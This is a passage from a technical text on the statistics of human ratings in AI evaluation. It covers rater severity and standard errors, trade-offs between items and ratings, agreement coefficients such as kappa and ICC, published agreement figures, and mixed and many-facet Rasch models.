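An evaluation report often gives a standard error calculated as though every rating came from a different person. Suppose that raters' severities have a variance of 0.25, that the remaining noise in a rating has a variance of 1, and that 10 raters give 100 ratings each to one system. Treated as 1,000 independent ratings, the average has a standard error of

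√((0.25 + 1) / 1,000) = 0.035

But the data contain only ten severities, each repeated 100 times. Counting the raters gives

√(0.25 / 10 + 1 / 1,000) = √0.026 = 0.161

The correct margin of error is more than four times as large as one that treats the 1,000 ratings as independent, and the ratings carry only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Doubling the number of ratings from the same ten raters would reduce the standard error only to 0.160, while spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 20 raters would reduce it to 0.116.

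This calculation leaves out the variance between items, which would add to both figures. It also treats the ten raters as a sample from a larger pool whose average the developer wants to know.

The comparison of two systems is much more precise if the same raters score both. For any one rater,

score of X − score of Y = (quality of X − severity + noise) − (quality of Y − severity + noise)

When the same ten raters score both systems, each rater's severity is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. If each rater gives 100 ratings to each system, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045. With a separate team of ten for each system, the severities don't cancel and the standard error is √(0.026 + 0.026) = 0.228. A true gap of 0.2 would be over four standard errors with shared raters and less than one with separate teams.

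Rater severity cancels completely only if each rater is equally severe with both systems. Some raters may dislike X's long disclaimers and so see a larger gap between the systems than others do. If the gap has a variance of 0.05 across raters, this adds 0.05/10 to the squared standard error, and the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.084. Severity doesn't cancel at all when a developer publishes a safety rate for one system alone, so an absolute rate needs more raters than a comparison does.

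The number of raters needed varies between studies. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesis systems for Indian languages, reports that the ranking became stable with about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. A new study might need more, because the researchers compared the rankings from subsets of raters with the ranking from the full data, which included the same people. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) describes a similar resampling of linguists' scores for text in Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. For the GPT models, the scores were still unreliable with 10 linguists.

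### More items or more ratings per item

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items, and researchers disagree about which to favor. Riley and colleagues recommend a single rating per item, because studies with one rating of each document were consistently more repeatable than studies with two ratings of half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends as many as 100 ratings per item for some purposes, even with fewer items.

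Most of the conflict disappears once the tasks are separated. Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average score. If N is the number of items, K the number of ratings per item and R the number of raters, the squared standard error of one system's average is roughly

item variance / N + rater variance / R + noise variance / (N × K)

If the budget sets the total number of ratings, N × K, the last term is fixed. The middle term depends on the number of raters. Choosing between more items and more ratings per item therefore changes only the first term, which is smallest when every rating goes to a new item. If the item variance is 0.5 in the ten-rater example, the standard error is 0.163 for 1,000 items rated once and 0.176 for 100 items rated ten times. The difference is small because variation in severity among the ten raters accounts for most of the error in both cases.

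Single ratings also suffice for some tests of classifiers. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, the best use of a labelling budget is to label more examples once each. Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of both classifiers. Suppose one safety classifier is right 90% of the time and another 85%, and raters apply the policy correctly 80% of the time. The measured accuracies are then 74% and 71%. The gap is smaller, but the better classifier still scores higher, and labelling more items will make the difference clear. This holds only if raters' mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes. If raters and one classifier both miss the same coded slurs, the labels will favour that classifier no matter how many are collected.

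Homan and colleagues study another task, comparing models by how closely they reproduce human ratings when people legitimately disagree. Suppose 60% of people would call a response unsafe. One model correctly predicts 60%, and another predicts 80%. The developer scores each model by its absolute error, the distance between its prediction and the share of raters who said "unsafe". With one rating per item, that share is always 0% or 100%, so the correct model has an average error of 0.48 and the wrong one 0.44. The wrong model scores better, and adding items only makes that result look more certain. With ten ratings per item, the errors are 0.12 and 0.21, and the correct model scores better.

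In this example, single ratings would rank the two models correctly if the developer squared the errors, because the average squared error would be 0.24 for the correct model and 0.28 for the other. The metric can therefore matter as much as the design.

In simulations based on real datasets, Homan and colleagues also found that whether more items or more ratings per item helped most depended on the metric. More ratings per item helped most when they measured the average size of the error. More items helped most when they counted only the items on which one model came closer than the other, since a small change in an error seldom changes which model is closer. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference in average error.

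For categorical ratings, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on every dataset for at least one metric, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. Other metrics may need more. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the same researchers, recommends collecting more items to measure agreement with the majority vote, and more ratings per item to capture the range of opinion.

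These simulations also favour large K for a reason that may not apply in practice. The better model imitates the human raters perfectly, the worse one is the same model with noise added, and both answer every item K times. Raising K therefore adds answers from the models as well as from the people, and a classifier that always gives the same answer to an item wouldn't benefit from the extra model answers.

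The problem is different for training labels, because a model can learn from noisy labels if their errors average out across many examples. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of label noise to a standard dataset of handwritten digits and trained classifiers on it. As the noise increased, relabeling existing examples became more useful relative to collecting new ones. Because digits have a correct answer, the finding supports repeated labels more directly when raters apply a written policy than when they judge matters of taste.

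A developer comparing two chatbots' breach rates under a clear policy should usually spend the budget on more prompts. A developer checking whether an automated grader reproduces the public's divided views needs many ratings of each response. A developer who wants to know what share of users would find one particular response offensive has to collect all the ratings on that response.

### The multi-level bootstrap

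Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation treats ratings of different items as independent, although in most datasets one person rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect that this assumption leaves out. They used a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing many samples from the data already collected. The same item or rater can be drawn more than once. Their procedure has five steps.

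1. Draw a set of items and a set of ratings to serve as the human standard.
2. Draw new raters for the same items to stand in for model A, which is then as close to the human standard as another group of people would be.
3. Draw ratings for model B in the same way, but alter a fixed share of them at random (30% in the main results), so that B really is worse.
4. Score A and B against the human standard and record the difference. For accuracy, the score is how often the most common label matches.
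5. Repeat this 1,000 times, then do the same with the ratings of A and B randomly mixed, so that there is no real difference to find. The p-value is the proportion of differences in the mixed data that exceed those in the original comparison.

A is always better, so with enough data the p-value should approach zero. The researchers varied how they drew the raters. When they tracked raters across items, they drew people and kept each person's ratings of all the chosen conversations, so a strict rater stayed strict throughout. In the untracked version, they drew raters separately for each conversation. This scatters the strict rater's labels and lets the severities average out in a way they wouldn't in a real study.

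On the DICES conversations, with 5,000 ratings (40 for each of 125 conversations), the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the untracked analysis makes the evidence look considerably stronger than it is. Tracking matters more when the models are closer. With only 20% of B's ratings altered, the difference in accuracy was significant at 25,000 ratings without tracking, but with tracking it wasn't significant at any number of ratings tested, up to 50,000.

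The Stanford toxicity data, a collection of social media comments, needed a third sampling method because a single small group of raters had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. The researchers drew whole batches, then comments and raters within each batch. The number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other metrics, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. They tested only a few numbers of ratings, and 1,000 was the only one between 500 and 2,500, so the increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

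The results also only partly fit Korn and Welty's rule that accuracy requires more items. At the smallest sufficient budget, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was 1 on the toxicity data but 40 on DICES. One reason may be that the toxicity comments have only about five raters each, so drawing more ratings mostly repeats the same people. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those of the toxicity data, which suggests that a dataset with few raters per item is poor evidence of what more raters would achieve.

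All of this requires the dataset to record which person gave each rating, and many public datasets leave that out. The tracked version, as described, also needs a crossed design. Pandita and colleagues note that sparse or overlapping assignments would require changes to the method.

### Choosing a design from a pilot

A developer can estimate most of these quantities before spending the main budget. Educational testers do this with generalizability theory, in which a first study estimates how much scores vary between people, tasks and raters, and a calculation then predicts the reliability of other designs. For the test of teachers' knowledge in *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017), doubling the questions to ten would raise reliability to about 0.71 with three raters and to a similar level with two, so the third rater would add little. The results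 also depend on the kind of rater. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two tasks and two raters gave a coefficient of 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters.

Reliability can mislead when the systems are similar. For n raters who all score every system, it is

reliability = variance between systems / (variance between systems + noise variance / n)

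*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a low value of 0.60 for a safety measure and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement among raters. Adding raters would raise the value without widening the differences between the models. For safety comparisons, the standard error of the difference is more useful, and a developer can plan for it as follows.

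1. **Name the result and the smallest difference that matters.** Suppose it is the gap between two systems' average safety scores, and a gap of 0.3 would change the decision to release. A standard error of 0.1 gives about an 85% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

2. **Run a small crossed pilot.** Eight raters could score both systems' responses to 40 prompts, which takes 640 ratings. The raters should be blinded and see the responses in random order, and the developer should record who gave each rating.

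3. **Estimate three variances:** how much the gap between the systems varies from prompt to prompt, how much it varies from rater to rater, and how much noise is left in a single rating. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.05 and 1.

4. **Predict the standard error for designs the budget allows.** When the same raters score both systems on the same prompts, its square is 0.6/N + 0.05/R + 2 × 1/(N × K), where N now counts prompts and K counts raters per prompt. Each design below takes 1,200 ratings.

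| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Raters in total | Standard error | Standard error if the rater variance is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.183 |
| 200 | 3 | 10 | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| 600 | 1 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.156 |
| 600 | 1 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.105 |

5. **Allow for a misleading pilot.** Eight raters say little about how much raters in general vary. Even under ideal conditions, the true variance could be four times the estimate, which is why the last column uses 0.2 instead of 0.05. Only the design with 30 raters stays close to the target in that case.

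6. **Add links.** With one rating per item, nobody can compare the raters' severities on shared items. A second rater could repeat 60 of the 600 prompts, with the pairs rotated as in the linked design, for 120 extra ratings. With 30 raters, neighbours in the rotation would share only about four responses, enough to notice a very unusual rater but too few to measure severity well. A developer who needs good estimates of severity has to pay for more overlap or use fewer raters.

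The formula in step 4 applies only to averages. For a majority vote or a measure of how closely a model matches the spread of opinion, the developer can instead resample whole raters from the pilot, as Pandita and colleagues did, and see which combination of items and ratings detects the difference. Eight raters are too few for this, because the resampled teams would keep repeating the same eight people.

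## Measuring agreement and reading the result

Once several raters have scored the same items, the developer can check how closely they agree. The usual measures of agreement depend heavily on how common each label is, and they can't detect a mistake that all the raters share, though researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of good labels.

### Agreement coefficients

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Some of this agreement comes from chance, especially when one label is much more common than the others.

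*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the measure to three or more raters. If an item can have several labels, the developer must also decide what counts as agreement. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of labelled web documents, counts any shared label as agreement.

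Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 0 and 4 count the same as ratings of 3 and 4. *Weighted kappa* penalises larger gaps more. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so ratings of 0 and 4 count 16 times as much as ratings of 3 and 4.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and it can use a different measure of disagreement for each type of scale.

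The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the items. It has two main versions:

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)

consistency = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

The consistency version ignores constant differences in severity, and the absolute version counts them as disagreement.

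| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels from two raters | Cohen's kappa, with percent agreement |
| Unordered labels from a fixed number of raters per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered scores from two raters | Weighted kappa |
| Any scale, many raters, incomplete overlap | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores with meaningful gaps | Intraclass correlation |

### Two tables with 92% agreement

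Suppose raters A and B label 100 responses in a test where harm is rare.

| Rare harm | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 responses. The agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

They then label 100 responses in a test where harm is common.

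| Common harm | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| A: unsafe | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They again agree on 92, but chance agreement is now only 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

The raters may have been equally accurate in both tests. We would expect both tables from two raters who each mislabel 4.2% of items, independently of each other, if 2% of the responses are truly unsafe in the rare-harm test and 50% in the other.

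The low kappa still points to a real problem. In the rare-harm test, each rater flags six responses when only two are unsafe, so about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms and the measured unsafe rate is three times the true rate. In the other test, 96% of the flags are correct. An error rate that has little effect when harm is common can badly distort a measurement of rare harm, and readers can't detect this from the 92% agreement alone.

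Kappa is also unstable when harm is rare. If both raters had flagged three of the same responses instead of two, and agreed that one fewer was safe, kappa would be 0.39. If they had both flagged only one, it would be 0.16. A developer who wants to know whether raters recognise a rare harm should therefore add known or likely examples of it to the agreement check and publish the whole table. The kappa from the enriched sample won't apply to ordinary traffic.

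Published results also show that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports three raters' labels for responses to several kinds of jailbreak. The raters were unanimous on 92% of the responses to DAN prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.527. For GCG, an automated attack, they were unanimous on only 80% of the responses, but kappa was higher, at 0.725. If all three raters gave every response one of two labels, the rarer label made up about 6% of the DAN labels and 41% of the GCG labels. *MME-Safety* (2026), which compares an automated grader with human majority votes, likewise attributes a kappa of 0.630 on one question to nearly all the samples having the same answer.

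### Shared bias and constant disagreement

Raters can have a kappa of 1 and still be wrong. Suppose four raters score the safety of five medical answers from 1 to 7, and we know the score each answer should get under the written policy.

| Answer | Policy score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong dose) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 (wrong dose) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
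| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Raters A and B agree perfectly, but both miss the wrong doses. C and D never give the same score because D is always two points harsher, yet their ratings are far more useful. The constant difference lowers their ICC for absolute agreement to 0.56 but leaves their ICC for consistency at 1. A model that estimates each rater's severity can remove this difference and recover the correct gaps between the answers. It can't detect any severity that C and D share, so their ratings alone don't establish where the scale should be centred.

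Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, generalise from cases like C and D. They collected labels for about 50,000 social media comments from more than 11,000 raters and estimated each rater's severity. They argue that raters needn't give identical ratings. If one rater is much stricter than another, we should expect their ratings of the same comment to differ. The model instead requires each rater to interpret the questions consistently across comments, so that a single severity figure summarises that rater well.

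The argument is sound when raters differ by a constant amount, but many differences vary. The reviewers of the interviewing agent described earlier differed in severity on one topic and hardly at all on another. Coarse scales also lose information. If a lenient rater labels both a mild insult and a credible threat "safe", no severity correction can recover the difference from those labels.

A rater can also consistently judge the wrong quality. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of different raters taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the problem, but interviews about how raters understood the question might.

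Many raters are inconsistent with themselves. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

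Selecting consistent raters could also change how severely the pool scores on average. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

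### Whether scores follow the seriousness of a violation

A rater who is consistent and agrees with colleagues may still give scores that convey little about how serious a violation is. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two metrics to test for this when raters score harm from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). Because nobody can observe true seriousness, the metrics compare the scores with a yes-or-no reference from either trained experts or the rest of the crowd.

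*Monotonic precision area* tests whether each step up the scale means something. For each score s, let p(s) be the share of items with that score that the reference counts as unsafe. The metric adds up how far p(s) exceeds the highest share found at lower scores:

Y(s) = Σ over i from 0 to s − 1 of [p(s) − max(p(0), …, p(i))]

The total over all scores is then divided by its maximum, which is 6 on a five-point scale. Suppose 10% of the items a rater scores 0 are unsafe, rising to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The result is 0.60. Another rater recognises harmless items but picks among 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random for the rest, so the share is 10% for a score of 0 and 50% for each of the other scores. The result is 0.27.

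*Weighted recall area* tests whether the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones:

Σ over s of P(score below s, if safe) × P(score equal to s, if unsafe)

This equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures, so a rater who gives many items the same score does badly.

Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to the text-to-image ratings from *Whose View of Safety?*, grouping raters by ethnicity, age and gender and taking each group's most common score. When the experts were the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision but separated safe from unsafe about as well as other groups. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, groups of Black raters came lowest on both metrics. These groups hadn't stood out against the experts, and Mishra and colleagues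 suggest this may be because the experts' guidelines cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd overlooks. A low result can therefore mean that a group differs from the reference, rather than that its members rate badly.

The results also varied by type of harm. Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision of the five ethnic groups on sexual images (0.34, against 0.45 for White raters) but the second highest on violent images. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, groups that considered religion important had lower monotonic precision. Raters aged 18 to 24 were the most responsive overall.

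In simulations where raters shifted some of their higher scores downwards, monotonic precision barely changed but weighted recall fell considerably. Leniency can therefore look like an inability to tell safe from unsafe. When the raters instead chose randomly among the scores above 0 for serious items, monotonic precision fell sharply, while weighted recall and standard rank correlations hardly changed.

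Comparisons between types of harm need more caution. Mishra and colleagues conclude that raters respond less to the seriousness of bias than to that of sexual or violent content. But p(s) depends on how many items are unsafe, so monotonic precision can differ between two sets of images even if raters are equally perceptive about both.

Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups, and suggest choosing the most responsive raters within every group. If responsiveness is measured against expert ratings, this would still favour the members of each group who think most like the experts, which makes it unsuitable when the aim is to measure the group's own opinion.

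### Published agreement for preference labels

Raters agreed only modestly in early preference data. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while raters hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If chance agreement on a choice between two responses is 50%, the three figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26. Anthropic had selected its workers mainly for the quality of their conversations, because it expected good writers to be good judges, and didn't filter them on agreement.

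Many preference datasets can't be used to measure agreement between raters because only one person judged each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists Anthropic's public data and PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people, as examples. The paper introduces a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

NVIDIA's datasets have much higher agreement, partly because of how the company filtered them. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three raters scored each response from 0 to 4. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest ratings of each response. Dropping responses on which raters were still more than two points apart raised it to 0.791. The filtering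 excluded about half of all ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar filters and reports 0.890.

Keeping only the closest ratings can produce high agreement even when people answer at random. If five people answer yes or no by tossing a coin, at least three will always give the same answer, so the three closest ratings will agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's longer scales, and clearer guidelines probably improved the ratings too, but 0.890 measures agreement among the ratings that were kept rather than among all the ratings collected. The filtering may still help training. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard benchmark, while the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response, scored 66.1%. The newer data also contained better responses, so the gain can't be attributed to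 agreement alone.

Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In HelpSteer3-Preference, it was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual prompts, whose raters came from a different vendor and more often gave scores near the middle. After allowing for the narrower spread, the estimated typical squared gap between two raters was about 0.87 for general prompts and 0.83 for multilingual prompts. The estimate is rough because the published spread was calculated from averaged scores, but it suggests that the multilingual raters disagreed no more than the others.

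### Published agreement for safety labels

Agreement on safety labels varies with what the raters judge. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested AI agents that use tools and had raters score them from 0 to 3. Raters gave exactly the same score in 49.6% of cases for helpfulness and 91.5% for the risk of the agent's actions. Allowing scores to differ by one point raised agreement on risk only to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements about risk were of two points or more. Raters also agreed 98.6% of the time on whether to flag misuse of a tool, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many flags there were. Two raters who each flagged 0.7% of episodes, and never the same one, would also agree 98.6% of the time.

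In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two raters decided whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items. They agreed on 85.5%. Kappa was 0.817 for the 5,748 items on which each rater chose either "warn" or "review", but this subset leaves out 87% of the disagreements, such as those in which one rater chose "warn" and the other "allow".

Other recent figures also depend on when researchers measured agreement and on which items. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels harmful steps in models' written reasoning, reports Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.80 for two groups of raters who had passed a screening test. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also reports 0.74, but for items on which three experts had initially voted three different ways. Kappa for those votes would be negative, so the 0.74 must describe labels given after the experts discussed the cases.

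Agreement is usually much lower when raters represent a population than when they apply a policy. In the text-to-image data, Mishra and colleagues report coefficients between 0.21 and 0.29 within groups defined by gender and ethnicity, and between 0.23 and 0.26 across them, so raters disagreed with members of their own group nearly as much as with everybody else.

### What majority votes and adjudication discard

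Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label. A majority vote discards how many raters disagreed. It removes random inconsistency well when most raters lean towards the right answer, but it increases errors when most lean towards the wrong one. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle flaw in a chemistry answer, a majority of three will notice it 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%.

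*BabelSafe* (2026) shows the limits of voting in practice. Ten raters checked each response in a sample against a label from a language model. Individual raters matched the model's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched it 82.7% of the time, counting 5–5 ties as failures. If each rater had matched independently with the same probability on every response, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The raters' disagreements with the model were therefore concentrated on particular responses, where extra votes don't help. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the raters or the model were wrong on those responses.

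In adjudication, another person decides the disputed items. This can bring in expertise that the first raters lacked, but it replaces their disagreement with the adjudicator's severity. In the rare-harm table above, the raters jointly flagged two responses and split on eight, so an adjudicator could set the unsafe rate anywhere from 2% to 10%. Adjudication also normally skips items the raters agree on, even when they are all wrong. *Guarding with Judgment* partly avoided this by also adjudicating 932 items the raters had agreed on, because a separate model had assessed them differently.

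Developers can use either method without losing information if they keep the original ratings alongside the final label, as Weidinger and colleagues did in STAR. Without those ratings, nobody can later estimate the raters' severities or recover the share of people who objected.

### Why a fixed pass mark for kappa is weakly grounded

Many researchers describe kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial". *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects* (2022) notes that Landis and Koch proposed these classes. The words make it easy to adopt a pass mark, such as 0.6, but they don't account for how common the harm is. The same two raters would fail that mark in the rare-harm test and pass it in the other test. *CourtGuard* calls agreement "moderate" both for the DAN attack, where the raters were unanimous on 92% of responses, and for the Puzzler attack, where they were unanimous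 on 64%.

Useful labels can also fail a pass mark. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, so many of them were borderline. Kappa was only 0.55. Replacing the original labels with the new ones still raised the average F1 score of classifiers trained on the same prompts from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines missed harms and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The gain is small, but with a pass mark of 0.6 the developers would have kept the worse labels.

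A developer can set a better requirement by checking whether the disagreement could change a decision. In the rare-harm example, the unsafe rate is between 2% and 10%, depending on how the eight disputed responses are settled. If the limit for release is 15%, the system passes however they are settled. If the limit is 5%, the developer has to resolve them before deciding, regardless of the kappa.

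## Estimating severity and use of the scale

To estimate raters' severity, a developer has to compare the scores that different raters gave the same items. The developer can't use a kappa to correct a score, because it doesn't show which of two raters is harsher or by how much.

### Two raters and four items

Suppose rater A scores items 1 to 3 and rater B scores items 2 to 4, on a scale where a higher score means a safer response.

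| Item | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | – | 4 |

B scored both shared items one point lower than A did, so B seems to be one point harsher. A would then have given item 4 a 5, the same score A gave item 1. Item 4's raw score is lower than item 1's, but their adjusted scores are equal.

Without the shared items, only A's 5 for item 1 and B's 4 for item 4 remain. Ignoring noise,

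quality of item 4 − quality of item 1 = −1 + (severity of B − severity of A)

Suppose rater B scores item 4 one point lower than rater A scores a different item. The gap depends on two unknowns, the difference in the raters' harshness and the difference in the items' quality. If B is one point harsher, the items are equal. If the raters are equally harsh, item 4 is a point worse, and if B is two points harsher, item 4 is a point better. All three explanations fit the scores perfectly. Thousands more ratings wouldn't help if A and B still never rated the same item and no other rater linked them.

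Two shared items are also weak evidence of a difference between A and B. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference has a standard error of 1 point, as large as the difference.

### Mixed models

With dozens of raters, nobody can work through every pair by hand. A mixed model estimates all the severities together:

rating = overall average + system + item − severity of the rater + noise

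The system term is how far one system's responses are above or below the overall average, and the item term is how far a single response departs from its system's average. The model is "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects. Systems are usually fixed effects, because the developer wants to know about these particular systems. Raters and items are usually random effects, which the model treats as draws from a larger population. Each random effect has a variance component, which is the amount of variation in the ratings that comes from that source, such as the raters.

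A model with no rater term treats differences in severity between raters as noise. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) therefore models its dialogue ratings both with and without a rater term. *Who and What?* (2026), a guide to analysing variation between raters, recommends considering random effects even for less subjective tasks.

The usual rater term is a random intercept, which gives each rater their own baseline. *PRISM-X* (2026), for instance, uses one intercept per participant to model the ratings from 0 to 100 that each participant gave to four AI systems in four subject areas. The intercept accounts for someone who gives everything low scores, but accounting for someone who dislikes one system requires a system-by-rater term, which lets the gap between systems differ from rater to rater.

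*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much raters can differ in severity. Eight language models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Because all three raters scored every summary, these differences cancel out in comparisons between the models.

The raters also disagreed about which systems were better. A standard test over the sentences found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant. This second test has little power with only three raters, so its result doesn't show that the systems are equal. It is still the right test for a developer who wants to know what Bangla speakers in general would prefer, because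 the first test is right only if these three raters' opinions are the only ones that matter.

The size of a variance component doesn't show how much harm it does. Differences in raters' overall severity made up 29.1% of the variance from random effects. The system-by-rater component isn't reported in the text, but it comes to about 3.5% when calculated from the published mean squares. That was enough to undermine the ranking, because the systems' averages differed by only 0.34 points from best to worst. Raters disagreed partly over length, as one rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji while another's didn't rise at all. Dropping one rater changed the top system in two of the three cases (the abstract implies all three), and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last.

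Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that three could never produce one however many sentences they scored. They are right that more sentences can't average out three people's preferences, but 27 is probably too low. Their calculation seems to treat all of the variance between the systems' averages, about 0.014, as real. But the raters' disagreements about the systems would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.023 on their own. The standard estimate of the real variance between the systems is therefore zero, and the study can't show how many raters would be enough.

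### The many-facet Rasch model

A mixed model of this kind subtracts the same number of points from a harsh rater's scores at every level of quality. That is a poor fit for short scales, where even a harsh rater gives an excellent response the top score. The many-facet Rasch model instead describes the probability of each score:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The other terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

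- θ is the quality of the response.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, such as accuracy or tone. It is high for criteria on which few responses score well. Papers on testing usually call the criterion an "item".
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ_k is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. When θ − δ − ρ equals τ_k, the two scores are equally likely.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 2, the thresholds are −1 and 1, and δ is 0. An average rater has ρ = 0 and a strict one has ρ = 1. For a middling response with θ = 1, the average rater's log-odds are 1 − (−1) = 2 for a score of 1 over 0, and 1 − 1 = 0 for a score of 2 over 1. The first row follows from these log-odds because the probabilities add up to 1.

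| Response | Rater | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling (θ = 1) | Average | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |
| Middling (θ = 1) | Strict | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |
| Excellent (θ = 4) | Average | 0% | 5% | 95% | 1.95 |
| Excellent (θ = 4) | Strict | 0% | 12% | 88% | 1.88 |

The same severity lowers the middling response's score by 0.4 points and the excellent one's by less than 0.1. If a developer measured severity on middling responses and then added 0.4 points to all the strict rater's scores, excellent responses would get scores above the top of the scale.

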